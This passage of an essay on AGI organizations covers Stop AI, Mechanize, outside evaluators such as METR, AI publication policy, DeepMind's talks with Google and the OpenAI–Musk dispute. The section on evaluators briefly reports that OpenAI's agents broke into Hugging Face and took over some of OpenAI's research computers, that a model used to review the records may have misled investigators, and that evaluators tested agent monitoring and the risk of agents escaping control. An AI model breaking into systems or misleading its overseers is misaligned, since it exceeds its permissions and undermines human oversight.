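Stop AI expelled Kirchner, one of its two founders, in November 2025. According to the group's statement, reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, he had assaulted a member who refused him access to money, and had made remarks renouncing nonviolence. The victim feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Stop AI warned the police, and OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner then disappeared and was still missing in April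 2026. That month Stop AI said that it had removed both founders in 2025, though Goldman reports no reason for Reichstadter's removal.

The April statement followed an attempt to firebomb Altman's home. The 20-year-old suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, none of them an explicit call for violence, according to PauseAI. He had also asked on Stop AI's forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting there after being told it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

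Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can drive anxious young followers to extremes. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, answered that people too easily lump peaceful campaigners together with violent ones, and that ignoring the campaigners' concerns feeds resentment. Weiss-Blatt has a point about the emotional effect of such language. But 34 messages on a server that anyone can join are weak evidence about the organization running it, and whether a warning is true doesn't depend on whether it might upset someone dangerous.

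Stop AI carried on with five co-leaders and kept protesting outside the labs. PauseAI stayed within the law, and its founder signed the statement against Anthropic in November 2026.

### From Epoch AI to Mechanize

People also leave research groups to speed up AI. In 2022, Tamay Besiroglu co-founded Epoch AI, a nonprofit that publishes data and forecasts about AI. In April 2025 he left with Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to start Mechanize, which builds simulated workplaces, tests and training data so that AI agents can learn to do people's jobs. Its stated aim is "the full automation of all work", and Besiroglu estimated the size of the market by adding up everyone's wages, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

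The announcement drew online abuse, which Dyos (2025) describes in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*. One of Epoch's directors remarked on social media that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday. Some effective altruists feared that, as with Anthropic, people from their movement were founding a company that would make AI more capable. But Marcus Abramovitch, an investor who supports effective altruism, backed Mechanize. He told TechCrunch, in a report that All Global News reposted as *AI Startup Aims to Replace Human Workers*, that he invested because he thought the team understood AI better than anyone else he knew.

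Mechanize's founders are hard to accuse of betraying Epoch's principles, because Epoch never promised to slow AI down. Epoch AI's *Funders* says its staff are split on whether advancing AI will be good for the world and that the organization is neutral. Epoch built a leading mathematics benchmark with OpenAI and has done paid work for Google DeepMind and xAI. One of Mechanize's founders had also said he expected AGI to take another 30 or 40 years, which makes automating office work look much less reckless.

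A donor who had funded Epoch's research in order to make AI safer would have better grounds for complaint. Researchers measure whether an AI can do a job by writing realistic tasks and a way to score them. An AI company can use the same kind of material, in bulk, to train a model to do that job. Epoch's donors had therefore helped the founders develop skills that were just as useful for building AI as for monitoring it.

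The largest of those donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), kept funding Epoch despite this. It gave $8.5 million in April 2025, the month Mechanize launched, and another $26 million in 2026, more than in all the previous years combined.

### Access, computing power and money

People who stay inside the labs object, with good reason, that outsiders can't study a model they aren't allowed to examine, can't afford the computers they need, and depend on the goodwill of a few donors.

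The complaint about donors is true of some groups. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 96% of the money in Epoch's published list of large donations. The AI Futures Project depends mainly on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one rich individual. METR is now in a much better position. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, and its supporters include several large foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute. It still has to recruit against companies whose pay, as Barnes complained, is "skyrocketing".

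Work outside the companies needs less computing power than it first appears, because evaluators have to run models but not train them. ARC's theoretical work and Kokotajlo's scenarios need hardly any. But $71 million is tiny compared with Anthropic's computing deals, and anyone who wants to try a new way of training frontier models will have to do it at a company. Evaluators also rely on the companies' models as research assistants. When METR investigated an incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, it used an OpenAI model to read the records, and afterwards could not rule out that the model had misled it.

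For years, the biggest obstacle for outside evaluators was getting access to models. A commenter on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, who seems to have worked on the arrangements, recalled how hard it was to keep a model running for METR while Anthropic was rebuilding its systems and both sides kept changing their contacts. The commenter proposed that once ten people at a company can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

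By 2026 outsiders were seeing much more. Anthropic let a METR employee spend three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of its system for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI. Both tests found weaknesses the companies had not known about. According to METR's *Why donate?*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of whether AI agents could escape their developers' control.

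In July OpenAI disclosed that, during a security evaluation, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood investigate. They had six days, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, and their 91-page report corrected the public account of why the agents had broken in.

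But OpenAI decided what the researchers could examine. Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to Altman that the company had reportedly dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the episode. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation "incomplete and limited in scope". It did not cover the agents' takeover of some of OpenAI's own research computers. METR had already asked for much broader access after serious incidents, including permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams want a federal body that can compel companies to hand over documents and testify.

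In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was starting to get access similar to an employee's and would publish its assessments. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything, because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it wants independent people to see the evidence and report their conclusions. Altman had promised the same in September. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the assessors are well chosen but judges that the agreements fall short of what Altman promised.

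An evaluator that depends on a company's permission has a reason to go easy on it. METR doesn't appear to have done so. It published an embarrassing report on OpenAI in August, and OpenAI still signed an agreement with METR in November. That is encouraging, but senators were demanding answers from OpenAI at the time, and shutting METR out would have looked bad. Nobody knows whether the companies will be as open once the public loses interest.

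Christiano raised another danger in 2021, when someone asked him how his research might turn out to have done harm. One of his answers was that it might give "social cover" to irresponsible projects that wanted to look as if they were helping with alignment. A company that invites evaluators in and then ignores their findings would get the same kind of cover.

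## Should AGI research be published?

Publishing AGI research can mean describing a method in a paper or releasing a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Readers of a paper still need skill, data and computers to use the method, but anyone who downloads the weights has a working system that its developer can't take back. Evaluators such as METR need a company's permission to study a closed model, whereas anyone can study an "open-weight" model, including people who want to misuse it.

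One argument for publishing AGI research is that if only a few companies know how to build AGI, everyone else depends on what those companies decide. Publishing also lets outsiders find mistakes, and it helps with hiring, because good researchers want other people to read their work. It can also help people whom companies have little reason to serve. For example, developers can adapt openly released models to languages with too little text to train a new model, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

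The case for withholding AGI research is that a careless or hostile reader can use a dangerous method as easily as a careful one. It is also hard to know in advance what will be dangerous. *We summarized the top info hazard articles* lists, as one risk, information that is harmless today but becomes dangerous after later advances. It also lists risks of secrecy, such as slower progress and workers who can't see what the whole project is for.

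People who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker first and publish once there is a fix. AI researchers have borrowed heavily from this practice, but Shevlane and Dafoe, in a passage quoted in MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020), urged caution about doing so. A software company can send out a patch, but there is no similar fix for the public's willingness to believe a fake news story.

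### OpenAI's promise and its exceptions

When it launched in December 2015, OpenAI (2015) said its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work" and that it would share any patents with the world. The announcement on its website now calls for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) and MIRI's *OpenAI and other news* (2015) both quote a more guarded original, with "as is possible safely" in place of "as possible".

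The founders had already planned exceptions in private. That November, Altman proposed bylaws requiring OpenAI to get its board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. He also wanted to mention the rule in researchers' employment contracts.

On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email warning that open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe and linking to a post on the blog Slate Star Codex. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints the email without the sender's name. Musk forwarded it to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Within the hour, Sutskever summarized the post as arguing that if a hard takeoff happens and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build an unsafe AI.

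Sutskever concluded that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He explained that the "Open" in the company's name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

Sutskever had added, in parentheses, that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". When OpenAI (2024) quoted the email against Musk in a blog post, it left this remark out of the main text. The remark shows that openness was partly a way to attract staff, and that the research director already expected it to end.

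In March 2016 a *Wired* fact-checker asked whether OpenAI was giving away all its research. Brockman drafted an answer saying that this was the best approach in the short term, but that it might later be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, though OpenAI would still give away all the benefits. Musk approved the answer. On an early "about" page, which lists Musk among the sponsors, OpenAI promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but expected to create formal processes for keeping technologies private when there were safety concerns.

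OpenAI made this a formal principle in its Charter. Clark (2018), who worked on policy at OpenAI, told a congressional committee that April that the Charter had recently been published. In it, OpenAI says it publishes most of its research but expects that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expects sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

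OpenAI therefore didn't invent the exception after the fact, but each time it gave safety as the reason. None of these statements allows it to withhold research to make money, and the "about" page rules that out.

### GPT-2, released in stages

OpenAI first acted on the Charter's clause in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. GPT-2 had learned from eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. On familiar topics it produced reasonable passages about half the time. OpenAI said in its post *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared people would use the model for fake news, impersonation, abuse and spam. It released a paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training data and the training code. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, wrote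 the post with Sutskever and others.

OpenAI called this an experiment and said it might be the wrong decision. It knew other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first and that everyone would have more time to discuss the consequences.

The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. It argued that although Photoshop had already made fakes possible, they had never been so easy to produce, and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out a case for release because that case had received little thoughtful attention, but the writer did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

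OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it gave outside partners early access to study the risks. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports what they found:

- People surveyed by Cornell researchers gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, barely above the 6.72 for the version released in August.
- Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. They tried it with white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material.
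- OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but this is weak support for delaying GPT-2's release, because the model may have written too poorly to be worth misusing. OpenAI also admitted that it couldn't know about every threat. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear of releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced" in retrospect. But he credits that fear with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, his term for releasing successive models so that society can adapt to each one. The delay turned out to be unnecessary, but it did little harm and gave OpenAI practice.

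A staged release also works only if nobody leaks the model. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, but first let people use the model through a hosted service. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

The developer also usually chooses who gets early access, so auditors may fear losing that access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose instead. Such a board would also help evaluators like METR.

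In 2020, OpenAI sold access to GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, instead of releasing its weights. From then on, caution and commercial interest both favoured secrecy, and outsiders could no longer tell which explained a particular decision. Altman still wants to put general AI "in the hands of as many people as possible", but he means that they should be able to use it, and customers with access to a closed model can't examine how it works internally.

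### MIRI keeps its results private

MIRI went further than OpenAI. In its *2018 Update*, Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually for a specific safety benefit.

Soares worried that a better understanding of how to align AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He thought MIRI's discoveries might be like interval arithmetic, which calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers so that users know how large the error could be. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI should spread discoveries of this kind as widely as possible. But they might instead be like probability theory, which can't recognize a cat in a photograph by itself but was central to the discovery of the methods that can. In that case, publishing them could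 speed up dangerous research years later. Soares thought it was very hard to tell in advance which kind a discovery would be.

He conceded that this mattered less if AGI was close, because a new theory would then have little time to influence anyone. But he didn't want a policy that was safe only if AGI came soon.

Soares also thought secrecy helped people think. Researchers who knew they might have to publish an idea tended to "flinch away" from it until they had considered how others could misuse it. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms where everyone had agreed not to share anything. This is plausible, but the evidence is self-reported, and Soares was one of the researchers.

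His remaining argument was that outsiders wouldn't gain much from half-finished work. He compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their ideas into a few equations. This argument is in tension with the worry about misuse, because notes too confused to help a friendly researcher are unlikely to help a reckless one either, at least until someone has worked on them for years.

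MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruitment would be harder, outsiders would give less useful feedback, and donors would struggle to judge the work.

Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher from 2015 to 2017, describes another drawback of secrecy in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. She says she and her colleagues were told not to ask what the others were working on, because the answer might reveal that a secret project existed. Instead, they were supposed to tell an executive about their projects, who could connect people doing similar work. She also says she was discouraged from writing a blog post about when AGI might arrive, because open discussion might bring it sooner. This is one critic's account. If it is accurate, MIRI was already keeping secrets from its own researchers before it announced the policy, which conflicts with the aim of helping them think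 freely.

The new policy had a mixed effect on donors. In *2018 AI Safety Literature Review*, which covered the field's research from 2017, the pseudonymous Larks had already warned that MIRI's work might become "increasingly illegible from the outside". Under the policy, a donor couldn't distinguish a result too dangerous to publish from no result at all. Yet in 2020 MIRI still received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, about two thirds of its funding that year, along with $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from everyone else. It felt secure enough to skip its winter fundraiser.

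That December, MIRI admitted that its main secret project had largely failed. There is no public sign that MIRI made a dangerous discovery, though if it did, the policy may have kept it from spreading.

Safety research also goes unpublished for more mundane reasons. Jacob Hilton, who runs ARC, told Transformer for *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write. OpenAI now has a blog for alignment work that is too early or too narrow for a full paper. In *Hello World*, OpenAI's researchers say they want feedback on work they otherwise wouldn't have published.

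### EleutherAI and Conjecture

Some people outside OpenAI set out to reproduce its closed models. In July 2020 Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI as a chat server for volunteers who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. In VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI’s GPT-3*, Leahy said it began as "something of a joke". Many early members were software engineers and hobbyists rather than academics. They wanted the public to be able to use a model like GPT-3, and to study its dangers.

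EleutherAI released the Pile, a large collection of training text, at the end of 2020 and its first models the following year. In early 2022 it released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion parameters. Its developers believed it was the largest model of its type with public weights, according to the paper *GPT-NeoX-20B*, though it was only about a ninth the size of GPT-3.

While training the model, the volunteers noticed that it kept improving for longer than they expected. EleutherAI's *Year Two* describes this as an early hint of a rule about how much text a model needs, which DeepMind published a few months later. A company that keeps such a finding secret can't assume that others won't discover it.

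Leahy and Black co-founded Conjecture, an alignment start-up, in 2022. The company adopted an internal policy for keeping potentially dangerous findings secret, and Leahy later campaigned for legal limits on building superintelligence.

Leahy's position changed less than it appears. In 2019 he had tried to reproduce GPT-2 and, after talking to researchers from OpenAI and MIRI, decided not to release the result. Wanting outsiders to study the kind of model that companies already have is consistent with opposing the publication of new methods. The distinction is harder to maintain in practice, because the tools for copying an old model also help people build a new one.

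EleutherAI continued as an open research group without them. In *The View from 30,000 Feet*, its members describe it as a "launch point" for new organizations, which suggests that Conjecture was a spin-off rather than a schism.

### Did openness split any organization?

None of the main departures from OpenAI or MIRI was chiefly about publication. The future founders of Anthropic helped write OpenAI's case for withholding GPT-2. SIAI disagreed with Goertzel about safety, but it paid for OpenCog's open-source code. EleutherAI is the clearest case of a group that formed in response to secrecy, but its founders didn't leave OpenAI to start it.

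By OpenAI's account, Musk left over control and money. He later complained about the company's lack of openness in his 2024 lawsuit, eight years after replying "Yup" to Sutskever's email. The email badly weakens any claim that OpenAI had promised to publish everything, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI could keep its research private for profit, because Sutskever's argument was about safety.

### How much time does secrecy buy?

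Withholding a model's weights delays access only until somebody else releases a model as good. OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2 for nine months and acknowledged that larger language models had been released by then. GPT-3 was harder to match. More than a year after OpenAI announced it, EleutherAI's largest model was still far smaller.

Nine months is long enough for defenders to fix many software flaws if they get the new model first. But even a year or two is probably too short to finish a theory of alignment, so people who share MIRI's view of the danger gain little from keeping weights secret.

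To judge whether more secrecy would help, researchers would need to know how developers of open-weight models learn to build them. If these developers rely on published papers, withholding methods would lengthen the delay before their models catch up with closed ones. If they make the same discoveries themselves, or train their models on the output of closed ones, withholding methods would achieve much less.

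Better records of misuse would help too. Investigators of cyberattacks and frauds could report which model the criminals used and whether an ordinary account on a closed model would have been enough. If criminals regularly switched to open-weight models after closed ones blocked their requests, that would be strong evidence for withholding weights. To measure the benefit of releasing weights, researchers could count the serious faults that outsiders found only because they had them.

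MIRI could test its own policy more easily. It gave up on its secret project years ago, so it could show the work to a few outside experts and ask whether publishing it would have helped anyone build more powerful AI.

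## Who should control an AGI organization, and who should pay for it?

AGI developers have had worse quarrels over money and control than over publication. Several founders wanted to prevent any single company or person from controlling AGI. But training large neural networks soon cost more than donations could cover, so they turned to companies and billionaires, who wanted some control in return.

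### DeepMind tries to leave Google's control

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. The founders made the sale conditional on Google not using their technology for military purposes and setting up a board to oversee the ethics of their work. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843* that, before the sale, the companies had signed an agreement giving this board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. If so, the founders sold their company without giving Google control of the technology they had founded it to build. Neither company published the agreement, and Google never named the board's members.

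The board did very little. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, hosted a meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, his rocket company. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, it was the board's only meeting, and an aide recalled that Musk thought the board was "basically bullshit". Musk was not a neutral judge, since he was helping to plan OpenAI that year, and Google had little reason to discuss DeepMind's plans with a future competitor.

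DeepMind's founders then asked for legal independence. Under the plan, which Suleyman describes in *The Coming Wave* (2023), DeepMind would become a "global interest company" with independent trustees, and Google would keep funding its research. The talks lasted years. In May 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Google had ended them.

Both sides had a reasonable case. DeepMind's founders thought that a technology as powerful as AGI should not belong to one company. Google had bought DeepMind and was covering its losses, which came to £477 million in 2019, and under the plan it would have kept paying with less say over the results. It is also unclear whether trustees would have been more accountable than Google, since shareholders and regulators can put pressure on Google and trustees picked with the founders' help might have answered to nobody.

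The military condition did not last either. *TIME* reported in 2024 that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts. In February 2025 Google dropped a public promise not to use AI for weapons. Because the founders worked for Google, they could hardly enforce a condition of the sale against it.

Suleyman left DeepMind during the negotiations, but apparently for other reasons. DeepMind put him on leave in August 2019, saying he was taking time out after ten hectic years, and he moved to a job at Google that December. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff had accused him of bullying and that DeepMind had hired a lawyer to investigate. Suleyman apologized for driving people too hard. He left Google in 2022, co-founded the start-up Inflection AI, and became head of Microsoft AI in 2024. Hassabis and Legg stayed, but did not win independence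 from Google. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

### OpenAI's founders agree that they need a company

Musk doubted from the start that OpenAI should be only a charity. In November 2015, three weeks before the launch, he wrote to Altman that it would probably be better to have "a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit", meaning an ordinary company with a charity beside it.

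The cost of computing raised the question again in 2017. In June, Sutskever told Musk that the smallest competitive cluster of machines had become 10 to 100 times larger. In July he asked to increase OpenAI's stock of GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible. That would cost about $12 million, plus $5–6 million to run them for a year. Musk could easily afford it, but Sutskever expected hardware spending to grow exponentially.

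The next day Brockman met Musk. In a text message that OpenAI published, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. Brockman and Sutskever agreed. Brockman soon proposed keeping the nonprofit until the end of 2017, starting a company for research and hardware in 2018, and eventually turning the work into a government project, for which he wrote question marks instead of a date. In August an OpenAI program beat leading players at a one-on-one version of the video game *Dota 2*. That evening Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step.

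### Musk's terms and "Honest Thoughts"

Musk wanted to be the company's chief executive and to own more than half of it. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and carried messages between him and OpenAI, told Brockman on 4 September that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about a stake of 50 to 60%. According to OpenAI, Musk said he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and needed full control because he had been burned by not having it in the past.

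Musk described his terms more mildly in an email of 13 September. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly as the board grew. He would have the right to appoint four directors, while Brockman, Sutskever and Altman would hold three seats. On a board of 16, this would give Musk a quarter of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with.

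But he also proposed that nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. Musk would have had a majority with four of the first seven seats, and any two of his appointees could have stopped the board from growing, so his control would have shrunk only if he allowed it.

Sutskever and Brockman nearly accepted, but on 20 September they changed their minds and sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They admitted they had kept their concerns to themselves because they feared losing both men as partners.

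They told Musk that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control and hated being a chief executive, yet he insisted on the title so that everyone would know he was in charge. Musk had argued that the others' greatest power was their ability to leave. They replied that once the company was on track to AGI, it would be much more important than any individual, so their threat to resign would not restrain him. They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it was a bad idea to respond by creating a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

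Altman also wanted to be chief executive, and Sutskever and Brockman had doubts about him too. They praised his answers to hard problems and said he had stood his ground over long-term control when they were ready to ignore it. But they could not fully trust his judgement in these talks because "we don't understand your cost function", meaning they didn't know what he was trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting the title had changed. They also asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals, six years before Sutskever voted to dismiss him.

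They also criticized themselves for letting the prospect of making money within two or three years distract them from the question of control. The email is good evidence because they had no lawsuit to win when they sent it, and it makes none of the four founders look good.

Musk answered nine minutes later, "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could either do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would not fund it again until they made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a start-up. Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

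### Tesla and the resignation

Musk did withhold money, according to OpenAI, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. In November, Brockman noted Musk's complaints that he had not expected to provide 70% of OpenAI's cash and that people named on its website had given nothing. Musk had some reason to feel let down, but he had promised in 2015 to cover whatever the others did not.

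In October, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever what Musk would accept as a commitment to the nonprofit. He wanted two more board seats and a promise that they would not quit for some time, or recruit OpenAI's staff if they did. They never agreed to these terms. In early November they discussed removing Musk from the board, but Sutskever thought it would be morally wrong, and they let Musk stay.

Musk now wanted OpenAI to merge into Tesla, his car company, which would have given it an immediate budget of a billion dollars. On 31 January 2018 he warned that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Days later he forwarded an email suggesting that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla "as its cash cow" and called the suggestion exactly right. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had also pointed out in "Honest Thoughts" that Tesla had a duty to make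 money for its shareholders. DeepMind's founders had much the same objection to Google.

Musk resigned from OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018. He told the staff that they should try to raise billions of dollars a year themselves and that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%." OpenAI did need billions, but Musk was wrong that only Tesla could supply them.

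The best figure for how much Musk gave OpenAI is about $38 million, which Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers listed among the undisputed facts in a January 2026 ruling (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*). That total includes $12.7 million for office rent, which Musk kept paying until September 2020. Musk's side had earlier given higher figures, about $44 million in a 2024 court filing and about $45 million in a statement by his lawyer that Fortune (2025) reported.

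### The capped-profit company

OpenAI announced its new capped-profit structure in March 2019. Investors could earn only up to a fixed limit, and a nonprofit would control the company and receive everything above that limit. OpenAI set the limit for its first investors at 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion.

If an ordinary company built AGI and it came to produce much of the world's wealth, the company's owners would be entitled to an enormous share. OpenAI's cap on returns was supposed to let it raise capital and still pass most of that wealth on to everyone else. Altman told Musk in a 2022 text message that the board could also cancel all the equity if safety required it.

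However, the limits were so high that they would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history. An OpenAI witness testified that they totaled "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would receive none of the leftover profit until investors had reached that total. The nonprofit also moved all its employees and "substantially all" its intellectual property into the company, though it kept legal control.

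Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in July 2019 and put in much more later. The ruling on FindLaw gives its terms:

| Year | Microsoft invested | Most it could receive | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
| 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20% a year from 2025 | 6 at first |

A limit that rises by 20% a year doubles in about four years, so it hardly restrains a patient investor. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing. For one year, it was the only company allowed to sell one of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could not make that model open source. When Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, heard about OpenAI's commercial plans in March 2018, he wondered whether its big donors knew of them. He couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could build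 "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

By February 2022 Altman was discussing with Microsoft how to remove the nonprofit from formal control. OpenAI gave up that idea in May 2025, after public opposition, but it abolished the caps on investors' returns that October. The business became a public benefit corporation, a company that may weigh a public mission against profit. The nonprofit kept control and received 26% of the shares, and Microsoft received about 27%.

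Whether the nonprofit gained from this depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose that investors' limits add up to C and that the company eventually pays out V, which is more than C. Under the old structure the nonprofit would receive V − C. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26V, which is the larger amount only if

V < C / 0.74, or about 1.35 × C.

If C were $250 billion, the nonprofit would be better off under the new structure only if total payouts stayed below about $340 billion. The real C was higher because later investors had their own caps, but the pattern is the same. The new structure gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is an ordinary success and less if AGI makes it extremely rich, which is the outcome the founders designed the cap for.

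### Musk v. Altman

Musk sued in a California state court in February 2024, dropped the case, and sued again in federal court that August. The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026.

Musk argued that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity he funded into a business that made them rich. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that Musk told Altman in 2015 that governance was "critical" because he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction, and that Altman replied weeks later with a plan for a "pure play" nonprofit. Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman had stakes worth more than $1.65 billion in companies such as Helion Energy and Cerebras, which had since made large deals with OpenAI. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos,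 the Daily Journal reported. Musk wanted any damages to go to OpenAI's charity and wanted Altman off the board.

OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk's gifts had no conditions specific enough to create a charitable trust, a fund that its managers must use for a stated public purpose. They said he was suing because he had failed to get control and wanted to help xAI. Altman testified that he felt Musk "had abandoned us" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). OpenAI's lawyers also pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, which is a strong answer to the charge that the founders had looted the charity, but a weaker one to a donor who had paid for a charity that would do research itself and share it.

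Musk's most damaging evidence was Brockman's private journal. In September 2017, while considering how to "get out from Elon", Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 6 November he wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". By "b-corp" the founders meant a public benefit corporation. He added that converting OpenAI without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

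OpenAI says the entry concerned terms its founders never accepted, which explains the remark about a lie quite well. But Altman and Brockman had already assured Musk in September that they wanted to continue as a nonprofit, and Brockman told him in January 2018 that they should try their best to remain one. In between, Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions". He was clearly less committed to the nonprofit than he let Musk believe. This does not show that he tricked Musk out of the $38 million, because Musk had given most of it before November 2017.

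In their closing arguments, both sides asked the jurors to decide who was telling the truth. Molo said of Altman that "if you don't believe him, they cannot win", according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). On 18 May, after deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so they did not have to decide whom to believe. Their verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims.

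Musk had three years to sue, so his August 2024 suit was in time only if he had no reason to know of the alleged wrong before August 2021. He said he realized it in late 2022, when he learned of Microsoft's $10 billion investment. But Altman had sent him draft terms for the new company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and in September 2020 Musk had written publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". The verdict is therefore not surprising, although the judge had found no evidence that Altman told him either how high the profit cap was or that the nonprofit had given up nearly everything it owned.

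The jury never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The judge had called that question "a toss-up" in 2025, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The jury also did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had broken such a trust or unfairly enriched themselves, whether Microsoft had helped them, or whether Musk had forfeited his claim by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival. The judge kept AI safety almost entirely out of the trial. Without the jury present, she called the trial "a gigantic irony", since Musk was building a for-profit AI company of his own.

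Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Fortune reported that the judge hinted an appeal would be difficult, because when his time to sue ran out is a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn such findings. Musk also has antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, which the court had set aside for later. In July he won an order that could lead to a hearing on them, though the judge had sounded sceptical (Swift and Wilts, 2026, *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*).

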